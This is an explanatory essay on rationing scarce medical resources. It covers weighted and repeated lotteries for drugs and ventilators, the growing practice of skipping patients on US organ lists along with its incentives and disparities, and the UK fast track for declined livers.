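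The survey probably overstates the resistance to the weighted lotteries that philosophers propose. It offered only an equal lottery, and the doctors in the scenario had the patients' full medical histories and no ties to the clinic. A real hospital might have to choose between a lottery and a score that predicts poorly. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney experiment, participants could either pick a patient themselves or flip a coin, and they chose the coin flip in nearly every kind of case.

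Still, people are reluctant to use a lottery even when they think patients are equally deserving. Thomas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Dutch students had to choose which of two patients got the only hospital bed. Most thought the two equally deserving, but only 17% used a coin to decide. A hospital that wants to use a lottery would need to explain it before a shortage and show that nobody can rig the result. UPMC hid the patients' identities from the staff who ran its antibody draw, and two of those staff members watched each step.

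### Repeated draws

A lottery is much less harsh if patients who lose can enter again, as they could on a transplant list. A patient with a 10% chance in each draw has a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. But a patient who is likely to die within weeks may get only one or two draws, so an organ lottery would have to give urgent patients much better odds or treat them separately.

The rule for allocating drugs can vary with the supply. UPMC entered each patient in its remdesivir lottery only once. It repeated its antibody lottery about every two weeks. By the time it ended that lottery in February 2022, everyone in the first group had received an offer.

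Repeating a ventilator lottery during treatment would be disastrous. Suppose two patients each need the same machine for ten days without a break, and staff toss a coin every morning to decide who gets it. The patient who wins the first toss would have to win the next nine as well, a chance of 1 in 512, so almost certainly neither patient would complete the treatment. A ventilator lottery therefore has to be used only to choose who starts treatment, with a separate rule for when treatment ends.

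### Skipping patients on US organ lists

Human discretion is the other way to depart from strict ranking, but Jain and colleagues do not accept it as a substitute for a lottery. Human decisions vary, but bias can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups, and nobody sets the odds in advance.

In the United States, non-profit organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals in the order that patients appear on a computer-generated list. Sometimes staff skip patients and offer an organ directly to a hospital that is likely to accept it. In February 2025, *The New York Times* reported that staff had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier.

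The usual justification for skipping patients on the list is that organs deteriorate while hospitals consider and decline them. This can be a good reason when kidneys are hard to place. Suppose 30 of every 100 such kidneys would go unused if staff followed the list, but only 5 if staff sent them straight to a willing hospital. Skipping would then allow 25 more transplants. But if only 2 of every 100 good kidneys would go unused under the list, skipping patients for those kidneys can add at most 2 transplants, while up to 98 patients miss out on a kidney they would have received.

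The organisations have a reason to skip patients more often than necessary. A federal rule completed in 2020 and 2021 requires them to meet performance standards to keep their contracts, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026) explains. One standard measures how many organs are transplanted, and a kidney counts equally whether it goes to the first patient on the list or the five-hundredth. The rule addresses a real problem, since thousands of organs a year go unrecovered or unused, but it rewards organisations for placing organs quickly and not for keeping to the list.

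Bypassing the list hurts patients near the top, whose hospitals might have accepted the organ. According to the *Times*, organs that bypassed the list went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates. Staff can cause this disparity without intending to. If they call hospitals that answer quickly and accept many organs, they favor those hospitals' patients, who may be better off than others on the list.

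In 2025, the federal government pressed the transplant network to reduce skipping. One result was the larger weight on distance in the lung score, which may make staff less tempted to skip patients because it moves those nearby up the list. This change does not set rules for when staff may skip someone. In October 2026, the health department published a National Kidney Care Plan, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as highlighting the lives and money that the donation system wastes. Pressure to use more organs could further increase skipping unless the network also limits it.

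The UK has a formal fast track for livers that hospitals have declined at every stage of the allocation scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant moved 2,006 livers to it in seven and a half years, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them. The fast track also departs from the ranking to avoid wasting livers, but only after the patients with priority have had a chance to receive them.
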